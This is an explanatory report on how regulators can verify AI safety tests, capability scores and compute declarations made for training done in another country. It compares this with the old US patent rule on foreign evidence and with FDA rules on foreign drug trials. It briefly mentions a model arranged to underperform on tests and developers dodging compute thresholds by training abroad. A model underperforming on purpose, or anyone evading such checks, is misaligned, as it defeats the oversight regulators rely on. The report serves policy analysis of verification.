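# Verifying AI safety tests and compute claims when the work is done in another country

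## What is claimed about an AI model, and why it matters where the work was done

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, and the developer, the data centre and the customers are often in different countries. Developers make claims about how much computing the training took, what the model can do and which safety tests it passed. Regulators, courts and public buyers have to decide whether to believe these claims. A government can in principle send an inspector, order the records and prosecute anyone who lied if the work took place at home, but it may have none of these powers if the work took place abroad.

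The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party". The scientists note that rules in the EU, the US and China already oblige developers to report on their own systems, but hold that this reporting does not replace outside oversight. When the work is done in another country, at least two governments are involved. The host state is the country where the training, testing or data centre is located. The receiving authority is the regulator, court or office elsewhere that must decide whether to believe what the developer tells it.

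### Three claims and the records that would prove them

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. A developer might report, for example, that its model refused a set of requests for help with pathogens. To prove this, it would need to produce the test transcripts (each prompt, each answer, and how the testers scored it) and evidence of exactly which version of the model gave the answers. The version is hard to establish because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. One remedy is to compare hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the model produces a different hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that the tested model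 and the sold model are the same. The record should also show when the tests were run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, includes among the claims worth verifying which evaluations a developer ran, at which points in training, and with what results.

Scher and Thiergart think a developer's own summary of the test results provides "very little confidence" by itself. They also warn that good records cannot make up for a poor test, such as one where the testers failed to draw out what the model can do or the developer arranged for it to underperform.

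A capability claim states what a model can do, usually as a score on a named test. The record that would prove it is the score together with the test set-up: the instructions, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, and the rule for marking an answer correct. These details can change a score greatly. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is about 97 percent. It would be honest to report either figure, but the higher one measures success within ten attempts rather than on a single attempt.

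The same result can serve as a capability claim in one setting and a safety evaluation in another. A model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities is a selling point to a security firm and a warning sign to a regulator, so the developer may have reason to emphasize it to the firm and play it down to the regulator.

A compute-use declaration is a developer's statement of how much computing a model took, on which chips and where. The supporting records are job logs, which list what ran on which chips and for how long, and a count of the chips by type. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verifier must establish both that the declaration is accurate and that there was no large undeclared use of computing, whether on disclosed or undisclosed chips.

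The developer or the company that runs the data centre holds almost all of these records, and both have reasons to guard them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, attributes this reluctance to competition, since firms fear for their trade secrets and states for their security. He writes that outside evaluators can generally ask a model questions and read its answers, but cannot examine its training data, algorithms or weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model).

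### FLOP, thresholds and an invented case

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^18 per second and reach a total of 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Estimating the total is harder for an outsider who doesn't have the logs.

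These totals have legal consequences because lawmakers have set thresholds for them. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP and several US state laws use 10^26, and developers of models above the threshold take on additional duties. The reasoning is that the size of a training run is, as Scher and Thiergart put it, sometimes a proxy for risk. The proxy is rough, and a model does not become dangerous just by passing 10^25 FLOP. The advantage is that a regulator can in principle measure compute before anyone has worked out what the model can do. The drawback is that a single number, reported by the developer, may determine whether the regulator looks any further.

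Suppose a developer in country A trains a model on chips that it rents in country B. It declares that the training used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, reports safety tests that its staff ran in A, and wants to sell the model in country C. Like the EU, C sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

The declared figure is 20 percent below the threshold. With the ten thousand chips described above, the declared run would take about 23 days, and roughly six more days would put it over the threshold. C's authority therefore has to determine, after the work is finished, whether a run in another country lasted 23 days or 29.

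A declaration that falls below a threshold is also partly a claim about what the developer did not do. A complete and honest log from the data centre in B would show that the declared run used about 5.6 million chip-hours, but it could not rule out another 1.4 million used elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's scientists mention that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that rely on tracking where chips are. Scher and Thiergart's answer is for a data centre to keep a register of all its chips' activity and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to allow a violation. This works only for data centres that keep such a register and let someone check it.

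### What a border takes away

C is largely free to make rules about all this. International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, quotes the definitions in the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of the law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is "the authority of a state to make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct". Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. (Between them lies jurisdiction to adjudicate, the power of courts and tribunals to apply the law to a case.)

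A state's power to make rules extends well beyond its territory. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) sets out the usual grounds. A state may regulate what happens on its soil and what its nationals do anywhere. It may also regulate acts abroad that cause injury at home, although this becomes controversial when the injury is purely economic. Under the protective principle, it may also regulate foreigners abroad who submit false statements to its officials. The Restatement's list of examples under that principle, reproduced on H2O's casebook page for *United States v. Campbell*, is somewhat narrower. It includes falsifying official documents and lying under oath to consular officials. C hardly needs to resolve this difference, since the developer files its declaration in C in order to sell there. C can require a truthful account of the training run wherever the run took place.

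Oxman explains that a state may not enforce its laws or perform any other governmental act on another state's territory without that state's consent, so C cannot count on several things abroad that it could take for granted at home.

One of them is entry to the site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023), criminal investigators who work in a foreign country without permission can prompt diplomatic protests and claims for reparations, and can themselves be prosecuted. Such investigations are extremely rare. If C wants to count chips in B, it needs B's agreement. A's agreement would not help, since A's own regulator would also need B's permission to enter the data centre.

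C also loses much of its power to compel documents and witnesses. A US subpoena, for example, generally has no force against a witness abroad unless the witness is a US national or resident, as Letters Blogatory's *What Good Is Section 1783?* (2022) explains. Companies are easier to reach if they have a local presence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *279. Subpoenas*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, American courts have ordered banks with branches in the United States to produce records from their foreign branches, even where this broke the secrecy laws of the country where the records were held. Foreign governments object strongly, and prosecutors need written approval before they try to get records this way. C may likewise be able to order documents from the developer's local subsidiary, but probably not from a data-centre operator in B that does no business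 in C. C's remaining option is to ask B for help. The United States has more than 70 treaties for mutual legal assistance, but they serve law enforcement, and an office that only approves products may have no similar arrangement to use.

C can make it an offence to file a false declaration, but it cannot arrest an engineer in B who altered the logs. The Congressional Research Service reports that US prosecutions for conduct abroad have been relatively few, and suggests that the obstacles may have become too great to overcome. The lack of a penalty also affects how far anyone should trust the declaration. *Decision and Order*, from a US criminal case, records one side's argument that a defendant's witnesses should not testify by video because any who were Swiss citizens would face neither extradition nor a perjury charge, so their testimony would probably be unreliable. This was not the court's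 finding, but the argument would apply equally well to a signed statement from a data centre in B.

C still controls its own market, so it can block the sale or require the developer to hand over records before approving it. But the developer has the most to gain from those records, and C would still have to decide how far to trust them.

### Refusal, weight and adverse inference

An authority in C's position can refuse the evidence, which means deciding the matter as though the developer had never filed it. A location-based evidence rule ties the admission or weight of evidence to where it was produced. American courts, however, generally admit testimony taken abroad under unfamiliar procedures unless the procedure makes it "inherently unreliable", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *285. Depositions*. In one case, a court approved depositions taken in France although the defendants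 were not present. The effect of refusal depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, refusing the declaration stops it from doing so. If C must show that the model is above the threshold, refusal leaves C with no evidence.

C can instead admit the evidence but give it less weight. The weight should depend on how much more likely the developer would be to produce the document if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that C begins with even odds that the model is below the line, and that every honest developer would supply a log showing 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If forgery is safe and easy, perhaps nine in ten developers above the line would supply the same log, so it should raise C's confidence only from 50 to about 53 percent. If inspections or penalties cut that share to one in ten, the log should raise C's confidence to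 about 91 percent. These figures are made up, but the gap between them illustrates how entry, compelled records and punishment can make a document stronger evidence.

An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it did not produce what the authority asked for. For example, C requests the job logs from B, the developer withholds them, and C concludes that they would have shown more than 10^25 FLOP. This goes further than finding the claim unproven, because C treats the withholding as evidence that the claim is false. The inference is reasonable to the extent that an honest developer would have handed the logs over. If B's law forbids their export, honest and dishonest developers will both withhold them, so C can't infer anything about the amount of compute from the missing logs.

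There are five main views of what C should do. It could disregard evidence from abroad; count that evidence if it can inspect the work behind it; accept the check made by the developer's home country; demand access because the model is sold in C, wherever the developer built it; or, if the states are rivals, rely on inspections agreed between their governments. The choice depends largely on four questions: what C can learn by testing the model itself, what it can know about a training run from outside the country where the run takes place, what monitoring inside the data centre could add, and what should happen if a developer or its government refuses access.

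## The view that evidence from abroad should not count: the old US patent rule

C's simplest response to a log from B is to ignore it. US patent law once did this with foreign evidence of when an invention was made. Until the 1990s, inventors could generally prove the date with work they had done in the United States, but not with the same work done in Canada or Japan. Congress relaxed the rule in 1993 and 1994 and repealed it in 2011 for newer applications. The cases and statutes from those years show how the exclusion worked, how people got around it and what replaced it.

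### The case for exclusion

Suppose a developer that trains its models in C gives the regulator one page of a job log. The regulator can order the remaining pages and question the engineer who kept them. If the page comes from B, the developer decides what else the regulator sees. A regulator that gives both pages the same weight rewards selective disclosure. A developer whose model is near the compute threshold would then have a reason to train it in B, where nobody from C can count the chips. Even if most foreign logs are accurate today, accepting them as evidence may lead developers to submit more misleading ones.

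A flat rule also means less work for C's staff. Without one, they would have to learn how B's data centres keep records, whether B punishes false statements and who owns the operator before they could weigh a log from B, and then do the same for every other host state. Developers can also predict how a flat rule will apply, and one that wants credit for a safety test can run it in C.

Excluding foreign evidence can make sense even when most of it is true. Suppose that 10 of every 100 foreign declarations are false and C cannot tell which. Accepting them all lets through 10 false ones, while rejecting them all burdens 90 honest developers. Rejecting them all does less harm only if accepting a false declaration is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That is plausible when a false declaration hides a dangerous model, but much less plausible when it only saves a developer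 some paperwork.

The traditional justification in patent law was also partly about proof. According to Wogan's *Introduction to Patent Law*, the theory was that US courts would find it too difficult to gather evidence of inventive work done abroad, and that crediting such work might not advance the useful arts in the United States. The second reason is about whom to reward, so it would apply even if the evidence were perfect.

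### Who invented first

The rule mattered mostly because, when two people independently made the same invention, American law gave the patent to whoever had invented it first, even if the other had filed first. The patent office decided who was first in an interference proceeding, in which each side tried to prove when it had made the invention. *The Effect of the Interference Rule Revisions Enacted in Response to NAFTA* (Bodenheimer, Kessler and Gosnell, 1995) defines conception as the moment when the inventor has a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. It describes the next step, reduction to practice, as "actual" when the inventor builds the product or performs the process and shows that it works for its purpose, and "constructive" when the inventor files a patent application describing the invention.

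The first inventor to conceive the invention generally won, provided they had worked diligently towards reduction to practice since just before the rival's conception. An inventor's own word was not enough to prove any of this. Bodenheimer and colleagues therefore advised keeping laboratory notebooks, patent law's nearest equivalent to a data centre's job logs. The notebooks were to have numbered pages, be written in permanent ink, and be signed by witnesses who understood the work but had taken no part in it.

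Under the version of Section 104 of the patent statute in force until 1993, an applicant or patentee could not establish a date of invention by "knowledge or use thereof, or other activity with respect thereto" in a foreign country. The United States Code's *Patentability of Inventions* (2011) reproduces that version. The rule depended on where the work was done, whatever the inventor's nationality, so even an American who invented something in Milan generally could not use his notebooks from there to prove the date.

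The United States did not have to adopt this rule. In an early infringement case in the Federal Reporter over an application filed in 1883, the court found no statute that distinguished inventions made abroad from those made at home. The patent office was already drawing that distinction in interferences by 1880, and section 104 derives from a 1946 act.

An invented example shows what the rule could do. Two chemists independently develop the same coating:

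| Event | Chemist in France | Chemist in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | 1 February 1985 | 1 September 1985 |
| Successful test of a sample | 1 June 1985 | 15 December 1985 |
| First patent application | 1 March 1986, in France | 1 May 1986, in the United States |

The French chemist also applies in the United States on 1 February 1987. Because this is within twelve months of her French application, she may use the French filing date, 1 March 1986. She may not use anything that happened in her laboratory before then, so that is the date of her invention for the purposes of the interference. The Ohio chemist gets the patent because he can prove a successful test eleven weeks earlier, even though she had the idea, tested it and filed before he did.

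The D.C. Circuit decided a similar case, *Monaco v. Hoffman*, in 1961. Ugo Monaco offered evidence that he had conceived an invention and reduced it to practice in Italy before Paul Hoffman did so in the United States. The patent office's board excluded it. Hoffman had completed his invention before Monaco filed in Italy, so Hoffman won, and the courts upheld the decision. The flat rule saved the board the effort of finding out whether Monaco's evidence was true.

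### Ways round the rule

The French chemist's filing date counted because it was on the public record and the United States had agreed by treaty to recognise filing dates from other countries' patent offices. The United States would not, however, consider the chemist's notebook recording the invention.

The rule also made an exception for people domiciled in the United States who made an invention while serving in another country, in operations by or on behalf of the US government. They had the same rights as if they had made the invention in the United States. The exception depended on the inventor's home and employer, and only loosely on whether an American court could obtain the evidence.

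An inventor could also bring knowledge of the invention into the country, but this was of limited help. *The Invention Was Made in This Country* (2022), a section of the patent office's manual for examiners, cites two relevant board decisions. *Kondo v. Martel* (1983) required proof of conception, reduction to practice and diligence in the United States. Under *Colbert v. Lofdahl* (1991), an inventor who had completed the work abroad and then disclosed it to people in the United States could use the disclosure only as evidence of conception. Suppose the French chemist had sent a full description to an agent in New York on 1 July 1985. Her conception date would have been two months earlier than her rival's. But she would still have had to show diligent work in the United States from just before 1 September until her French filing in March, and her successful test in June would not have counted.

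*Scott v. Koyama*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2002, concerned two patent filings for a process to make a refrigerant. Koyama's team filed in Japan on 13 March 1990, and Scott's filed in the United Kingdom sixteen days later. Before Koyama's filing date, Scott's employer had sent its American subsidiary a full description of the process, along with data from England showing that it worked. The court accepted the description as conception in the United States. Scott argued that repeating the chemistry there would have been inefficient and unnecessary, but the court did not accept the data as reduction to practice, because someone had to carry out the process in the United States, not just report it. Scott won despite this ruling, because the court held that diligence could include activity other than laboratory work. The outcome therefore depended on what his side had done in the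 United States between the disclosure and his British filing.

In the Federal Circuit case *Solvay S.A. v. Honeywell International* (2014), Honeywell had repeated a foreign experiment in the United States. Russian engineers had developed a process for making a hydrofluorocarbon and sent Honeywell a report in July 1994. Honeywell ran the process in 1995, before the October priority date of Solvay's patent on it. Nobody disputed that the Russians had invented the process first and made it work in Russia. That alone could not defeat Solvay's patent, because section 102(g)(2) required that the earlier invention be "made in this country". The majority held that Honeywell's repetition satisfied this requirement because the Russians had authorised it. Judge Newman dissented, objecting that a private experiment nobody else could have known about should not invalidate a patent.

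Even the date an idea entered the United States could be hard to prove. Finnegan's *Clear and Convincing Evidence of “Made in This Country” Must Be Presented* (2012), a law firm's note on *Amkor v. International Trade Commission*, describes a challenge to a chip-packaging patent based on an earlier foreign invention. The challenger could show only that someone had disclosed the invention in the United States within a range of dates. The first thirty days of that range fell before the patent holder's possible conception dates, and the last thirty-one overlapped with them. This was not the clear and convincing evidence needed to invalidate a patent, so the challenge failed.

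These cases count against the claim that excluding foreign evidence is easy and predictable. It was both in *Monaco*, where the evidence was plainly foreign, but once companies had laboratories and partners in several countries, lawyers could argue at length about what had happened where. An AI developer with staff in country A and chips in country B would raise the same difficulty, since a safety test might run on a server in B while people in A scored the answers.

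A gap in the rule also weakens the argument that evidence abroad was out of reach. The rule did not apply to derivation, the claim that one party had taken the invention from the other, so officials could consider a French notebook as proof of derivation even though they could not consider it as proof of an invention's date. *What Article 1709(7) Of NAFTA Will Mean To Canadian Practitioners* (Gholz, 1993) cites a 1974 decision on this exception and reports that parties routinely offered evidence of derivation abroad.

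### From exclusion to inference

Gholz, an American patent attorney who specialised in interferences, called the rule "blatantly protectionist" in practice. It mostly hurt foreigners, even though it did not mention nationality, because people usually invent things in their home countries. Canada and Mexico negotiated for its removal. Article 1709(7) of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) forbade discrimination in patent rights based on which of the three countries an invention came from.

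Congress amended section 104 in December 1993 to admit proof of inventive work in Canada and Mexico. A year later it extended this to every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for applications filed from 1 January 1996. An applicant still could not use Canadian or Mexican work to prove a date before 8 December 1993, or work in other WTO countries to prove one before 1 January 1996. A Japanese laboratory's notebooks from 1994, for example, could not establish a 1994 date. Work in any other foreign country remained excluded, and neither amendment changed the "made in this country" test that mattered in *Solvay*.

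American companies had worried that a Canadian party would produce its favourable records and then cite Canadian law as a reason to withhold the rest. A committee of the American Intellectual Property Law Association proposed barring a party from relying on any Canadian activity if testimony or documents about a date of invention were not available in Canada, "for any reason", to the extent that they would have been in the United States. Gholz, a committee member, dissented. The missing evidence did not have to be connected to the evidence a party was offering, so he expected lawyers to exclude everything Canadian by showing that Canada had no equivalent of the American law on compelling outside witnesses. Other attorneys read the draft more narrowly and thought the opponent would have to seek particular evidence and fail to get it. Gholz replied that lawyers would then deliberately look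 for an unwilling witness. The same could happen in AI. If C discarded all of B's evidence whenever B withheld one record, a competitor or an unfriendly official could cause that by asking for a record that B was certain to withhold.

Congress chose a milder remedy. Under section 104(a)(3), as set out in the United States Code, if a party requested information from a NAFTA or WTO country and did not receive it to the extent it could have in the United States, the tribunal had to "draw appropriate inferences" in that party's favour. If the Ohio chemist requested the missing pages of a Toronto rival's notebook and the rival did not produce them, the tribunal might infer that the rival's sample had failed its test. The rest of the rival's evidence would remain in the case.

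The tribunal had to draw an inference, but the word "appropriate" let it decide what to infer. A foreign ban on exporting the records did not clearly excuse a party for failing to produce them. Gholz reports that the chairman of the patent office's board had said before the amendment that officials would penalise a Canadian party for not producing records they had ordered, even if a Canadian statute prevented it from complying. Honest parties would also withhold records under such a ban, so the penalty makes more sense as a way to assign risk than as a way to find the truth. It puts the risk of foreign secrecy law on the party that wants to benefit from the foreign work.

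The patent office's 1995 interference rules addressed the risk that foreign witnesses could lie without being punished. As Bodenheimer and colleagues describe the rules, officials would decide the weight of foreign testimony case by case, but might give it little or none unless the party offering it proved two things by clear and convincing evidence. False testimony in an interference had to be punishable as perjury in the country where the witness testified, and the punishment had to be at least similar to the American one, which included up to five years in prison. Bodenheimer and colleagues expected that parties would often pay for foreign witnesses to travel to the United States instead. C could encourage the same thing by giving more weight to testimony from a data-centre engineer who comes to C and testifies under oath, although this would not give C access to the data centre's other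 records.

### Repeal

The America Invents Act, which became law on 16 September 2011, moved the US from a system that the USPTO, the US patent office, calls "first to invent" to one it calls "first inventor to file". For applications whose claims all have an effective filing date on or after 16 March 2013, priority generally depends on that date, so it rarely matters when anyone had the idea. Congress repealed section 104 for these applications. The older rules still govern patents from before the change, some of which will remain in force into the early 2030s.

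The Act also allowed public use or sale of an invention abroad to count against a patent application. Under the old law, use or sale could count only if it had taken place in the United States. A sale in Germany, for example, can now defeat an American application.

One surviving location rule is in section 273 of the patent statute, which gives a defence to companies that were already using an invention commercially before someone else patented it. The use must have taken place in the United States, at least a year before the relevant filing or disclosure date. A company that ran the process only at a factory in Germany cannot use the defence, however good its records are. The location rule applies to the use and not to the evidence, so a company may prove its American use with documents kept in Germany.

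With the repeal, Congress changed the legal test from who invented first, a private event in a laboratory, to who filed first, a public event at a patent office. Foreign notebooks then mattered less, though they were no easier to check. An AI regulator could sometimes make a similar change by basing a developer's duties on tests of the finished model, or by requiring the developer to register a training run before starting it. The regulator would still have to find out whether a registered run matched the plan, but it would have a dated commitment to compare with later evidence.

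### How far the analogy holds

The old patent rule concerned the date when an inventor thought of an invention, which no one could determine by examining the invention itself. A coating is the same whether its inventor thought of it in February or in September. Safety evaluations and capability claims are different because the model still exists. If C disregards a test that the developer ran in A, it can ask for access to the model and run the test again, as Honeywell did with the Russian process. Excluding the first test takes extra time and money, but C can still get the answer. It also gives the developer a reason to cooperate with the new test.

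A compute-use declaration is much more like a date of invention. Running the model in C will not by itself show whether the chips in B were busy for 23 days or 29. C has a reason to exclude the declaration because it has no easy way to check it, but exclusion is also more harmful because C has no easy way to replace it. The French chemist could rely on her filing date instead, whereas the developer has nothing similar. Without the declaration, C has to presume either that every foreign model is above the threshold, which puts duties meant for the largest developers on small ones abroad, or that every foreign model is below it, which lets evaders avoid those duties.

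The harm from mistakes is a stronger reason to exclude foreign evidence in AI than it was in patents. In a patent interference, a tribunal gave the patent to the wrong person whether it wrongly believed the foreign inventor or wrongly disbelieved her. These mistakes were about equally bad, so if accuracy was all that mattered, ignoring foreign notebooks made sense only if more than half of them were misleading. Wrongly clearing a dangerous AI model may do far more harm than wrongly demanding another test, so a regulator can reasonably ignore evidence that is much more likely than not to be true.

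This applies only to evidence in the developer's favour. If a developer in A reports that its own tests found the model useful for making a pathogen, C should take the report seriously even though the tests took place abroad, because the developer has little reason to invent such a result. A sensible exclusion rule for AI would therefore bar foreign evidence as grounds for lighter treatment but allow it as a warning.

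Some recent American bills go further than section 104 did and would exclude the AI system itself. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would generally stop federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get its product off the list of banned systems by showing that it was free of those governments' control, but a good safety record alone would not be enough. Proposals to refuse Chinese drug-trial data would leave a company free to repeat the trial elsewhere, but a ban on a model because of its origin gives the developer no reason to produce better evidence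 of safety.

Such a ban removes the need to decide how far to trust foreign safety tests, but someone still has to establish where a model came from. An American company might take an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from China, train it further and sell it under a new name. To apply the ban, an agency would need to know which model the company started from and who controlled that model's developer. Some of the records showing this would probably be in China.

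## The view that foreign evidence counts if it can be inspected: drug trials and company audits

A log from B is weak evidence mainly because C cannot see the rest of it. If C's inspectors could enter the data centre, choose which days of the log to read and question the engineers who kept it, the log would be worth about as much as one from C's own territory. On this view, an authority should judge evidence by whether it can check the work, not by where the work was done. If it cannot check the work, the applicant cannot use the evidence.

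Under an inspection rule, the Milan inventor's notebook would have counted as evidence. The patent office generally ignored it, even if he was willing to produce every page and fly to Washington to testify.

The prospect of an inspection can also strengthen evidence that C never checks, because fewer dishonest developers will forge a log if they fear a visit.

It also makes sense for the applicant to bear the consequences when a host state refuses inspectors, because the developer, not C, chose where to train the model. A developer that expects its records to be discounted without inspection will prefer a host state that admits inspectors, and a state that wants the data-centre business then has a reason to do so.

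The United States applies rules of this kind to foreign drug trials and to the foreign auditors of companies listed on its stock exchanges.

### What the FDA asks of a foreign trial

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A trial in Poland or China does not need one, though the company may choose to run it under one. Section 312.120 of the FDA's regulations sets out when the agency will rely on a foreign trial that had no IND. The section's present form comes from the FDA's *Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2008).

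The trial must be well designed, well conducted and follow good clinical practice. The regulation defines good clinical practice as a standard for designing, running, monitoring, recording and reporting trials that provides assurance that the results are credible and the subjects were protected. An independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts and continue to review it. The subjects must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for some life-threatening situations.

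The FDA must also be able to validate the data through an on-site inspection "if necessary", but it does not have to inspect every site.

The company must then document all this by describing the investigators' qualifications, the research facilities, the protocol and results, how it obtained consent, what it paid or gave the subjects, and how it monitored the trial and trained the investigators. The FDA explained that it asks for a description of foreign facilities because it is less likely to know them, and that the description helps it decide which sites to inspect. The company must also make case records and hospital records available if the FDA asks.

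Several companies and trade groups wanted an easier way to comply. One commenter asked the FDA to waive the requirements for trials registered in the EU's database or conducted under Japan's version of good clinical practice. The FDA refused. It accepted that a trial run under the main international guideline would meet its standard, but a company's statement that it had followed the guideline was not enough. An AI developer's assurance that it followed its own safety framework would be insufficient for the same reason, since C would learn which rules the developer claimed to follow but not what it did.

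If a trial does not meet the conditions, the FDA will not accept it as support for an application, but will still examine the data because they may bear on the drug's safety. A badly documented trial therefore cannot help the company but can still alert the agency to a side effect, an asymmetry that the patent rule lacked. The consequence is also milder than the adverse inference in patent law, because the FDA treats the favourable result as unproven and need not conclude that it is false.

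The agency can waive requirements on request. Where foreign law forbids disclosure of the records, it can agree with the company on another way to validate the data. Without such an agreement, it will not rely on the data.

An application based only on foreign data must also meet section 314.106, reproduced in FindLaw's *Foreign data*, which sets three conditions for approval. The data must apply to the American population and American medical practice. Investigators of recognised competence must have done the work. The FDA must either consider the data valid without an inspection or be able to validate them through an inspection "or other appropriate means". If an application fails any of these conditions, the FDA cannot approve it on the foreign data alone, although the regulation requires the FDA to apply the policy flexibly.

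The condition about population has a close parallel in AI. A developer in A might test its model's refusals in English, with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and then sell the model in C without the filter to people who write in another language. An inspector could confirm the whole test record and still learn little about how the model will behave when the public in C uses it.

### What changed in 2008

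Before 2008, the FDA required these trials to follow either the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles from the World Medical Association, or local law, whichever protected subjects better. The new rule replaced the declaration with good clinical practice and explicitly required that the FDA be able to validate the trials on site.

Many of the 32 comments were hostile. Critics said that the declaration was the leading international standard on research ethics, that doctors' associations from 82 countries supported it, and that dropping it could expose people in poor countries to abuse. The FDA replied that good clinical practice also protects subjects and that the declaration does not explain how to ensure that a trial is run properly. It also objected to tying its regulation to a document that others could rewrite. The 2000 version, for instance, restricted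 placebo use in a way that the US government thought inconsistent with American law. For the same reason, the FDA did not write the international guideline on good clinical practice into its regulation, even though the agency had helped produce the guideline.

The FDA already accepted data from foreign trials before it changed its rules in 2008. The new rule stated more clearly what a foreign trial had to prove and that the agency must be able to inspect it. Some accounts make the change sound larger than it was. Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, told a House subcommittee that the FDA had changed its rules in 2008 to let companies rely on foreign trial data, and that China then overhauled its own system.

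### How often anyone goes to look

The FDA seldom inspects foreign trial sites. In 2010 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 80 percent of the drug and biologic applications approved in fiscal year 2008 contained data from foreign trials. The FDA had inspected 0.7 percent of the foreign sites, compared with 1.9 percent of the domestic ones. According to the Government Accountability Office, the FDA inspected clinical trial sites in China 46 times between October 2011 and March 2023, or about four times a year.

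One reason is that FDA staff have no legal authority to demand entry at a foreign site, as FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections* points out. A foreign site lets them in because the company needs the FDA's approval. The host government also has to let them into the country, and China has delayed inspections by withholding visas. The inspectors who cover foreign sites travel constantly, and high turnover has left the agency short of them.

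Inspecting a small share of sites is much more likely to catch widespread fraud than fraud at a single site. Suppose a trial has 50 sites and the FDA picks three at random. If one site invented its patients, the FDA has a 6 percent chance of picking it. If ten sites did, the FDA has about a 50 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Real inspectors choose sites by risk and should do better than this, but they are still more likely to discover fraud when it is widespread.

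The inspections that do take place rarely find serious problems. Hayes (2025), in *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance*, reports that 0.3 percent (about seven) of 2,386 routine inspections connected with drug applications between 2017 and 2023 required official action. This is reassuring about the sites the FDA visited, but it is much weaker evidence about foreign sites it could not reach, since a site with something to hide has more reason to keep inspectors out.

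Advance notice is another weakness. McCarty (2025), in *FDA to conduct unannounced inspections at OUS sites*, reports that the FDA typically warned foreign facilities before inspecting them but did not do the same for American manufacturers, and that in May 2025 it said it would stop giving these warnings. The change mainly concerned factories. Inspectors who arrive unannounced at a foreign trial site still need visas and someone willing to open the records.

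### The dispute of 2026

China accounted for less than 8 percent of the world's clinical trials in 2010, and by 2020 it had overtaken the United States in annual registered trials, according to research cited by the trade publication BioSpace. Several members of Congress now think inspection cannot keep up.

At the end of April 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved a report accompanying H.R. 8646, the bill that funds the FDA for fiscal year 2027. The report would stop companies from supporting an IND with trial results from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, by barring the FDA from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a significant departure from the current framework in *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data*. Such reports create no legal obligations, although agencies take them seriously, according to Maynard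 Nexsen's *FY2027 Appropriations Committee Report (H.R. 8646)* (2026). BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) judged the language unlikely to survive. The House later passed the bill and sent it to the Senate, according to Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*.

The proposal resembles the old section 104 but is worse in one respect. Read literally, its ban on "reviewing, or considering" data applies to evidence of harm as well as to favorable results. An IND is a request for permission to start giving a drug to people, so if an earlier trial in Shanghai had harmed its subjects, the FDA would want to know before an American trial began. A company could hardly object, though, if the agency read the ban more narrowly.

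In August, after reports of three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China, Representatives John Moolenaar and Ben Cline urged the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless the agency had inspected the site within the previous twelve months. The FDA can already inspect these sites, but the proposal would require it to do so before accepting their data. At four inspections a year, it could accept data from about four Chinese sites. Accepting data from a hundred would take about 25 times as many inspections, so without many more inspectors the proposal would come close to a ban.

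In the FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional*, published on 2 September 2026, four senior officials wrote that the agency must be able to validate clinical data and that this standard "does not depend on geography". They acknowledged that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, and that some host countries may lack the capacity or authority to supervise trials as the FDA would expect. They wrote that companies should treat an inability to inspect as "a material factor in their regulatory strategy, not an administrative footnote" (quoted in BioSpace).

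The officials promised more foreign inspections, including of early-stage trials, and new site-selection criteria that account for risks in particular countries. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) adds that the agency will disclose more about cases where sites deny access or attach conditions to it. Past audits of trials found invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed side effects.

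The existing system can work in China. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*, another law firm's note, gives the example of penpulimab, which the FDA approved in April 2025. FDA staff inspected investigators in China, including three who had worked on a trial run entirely there. A flat rule against Chinese data would have excluded that trial even though the agency had checked it.

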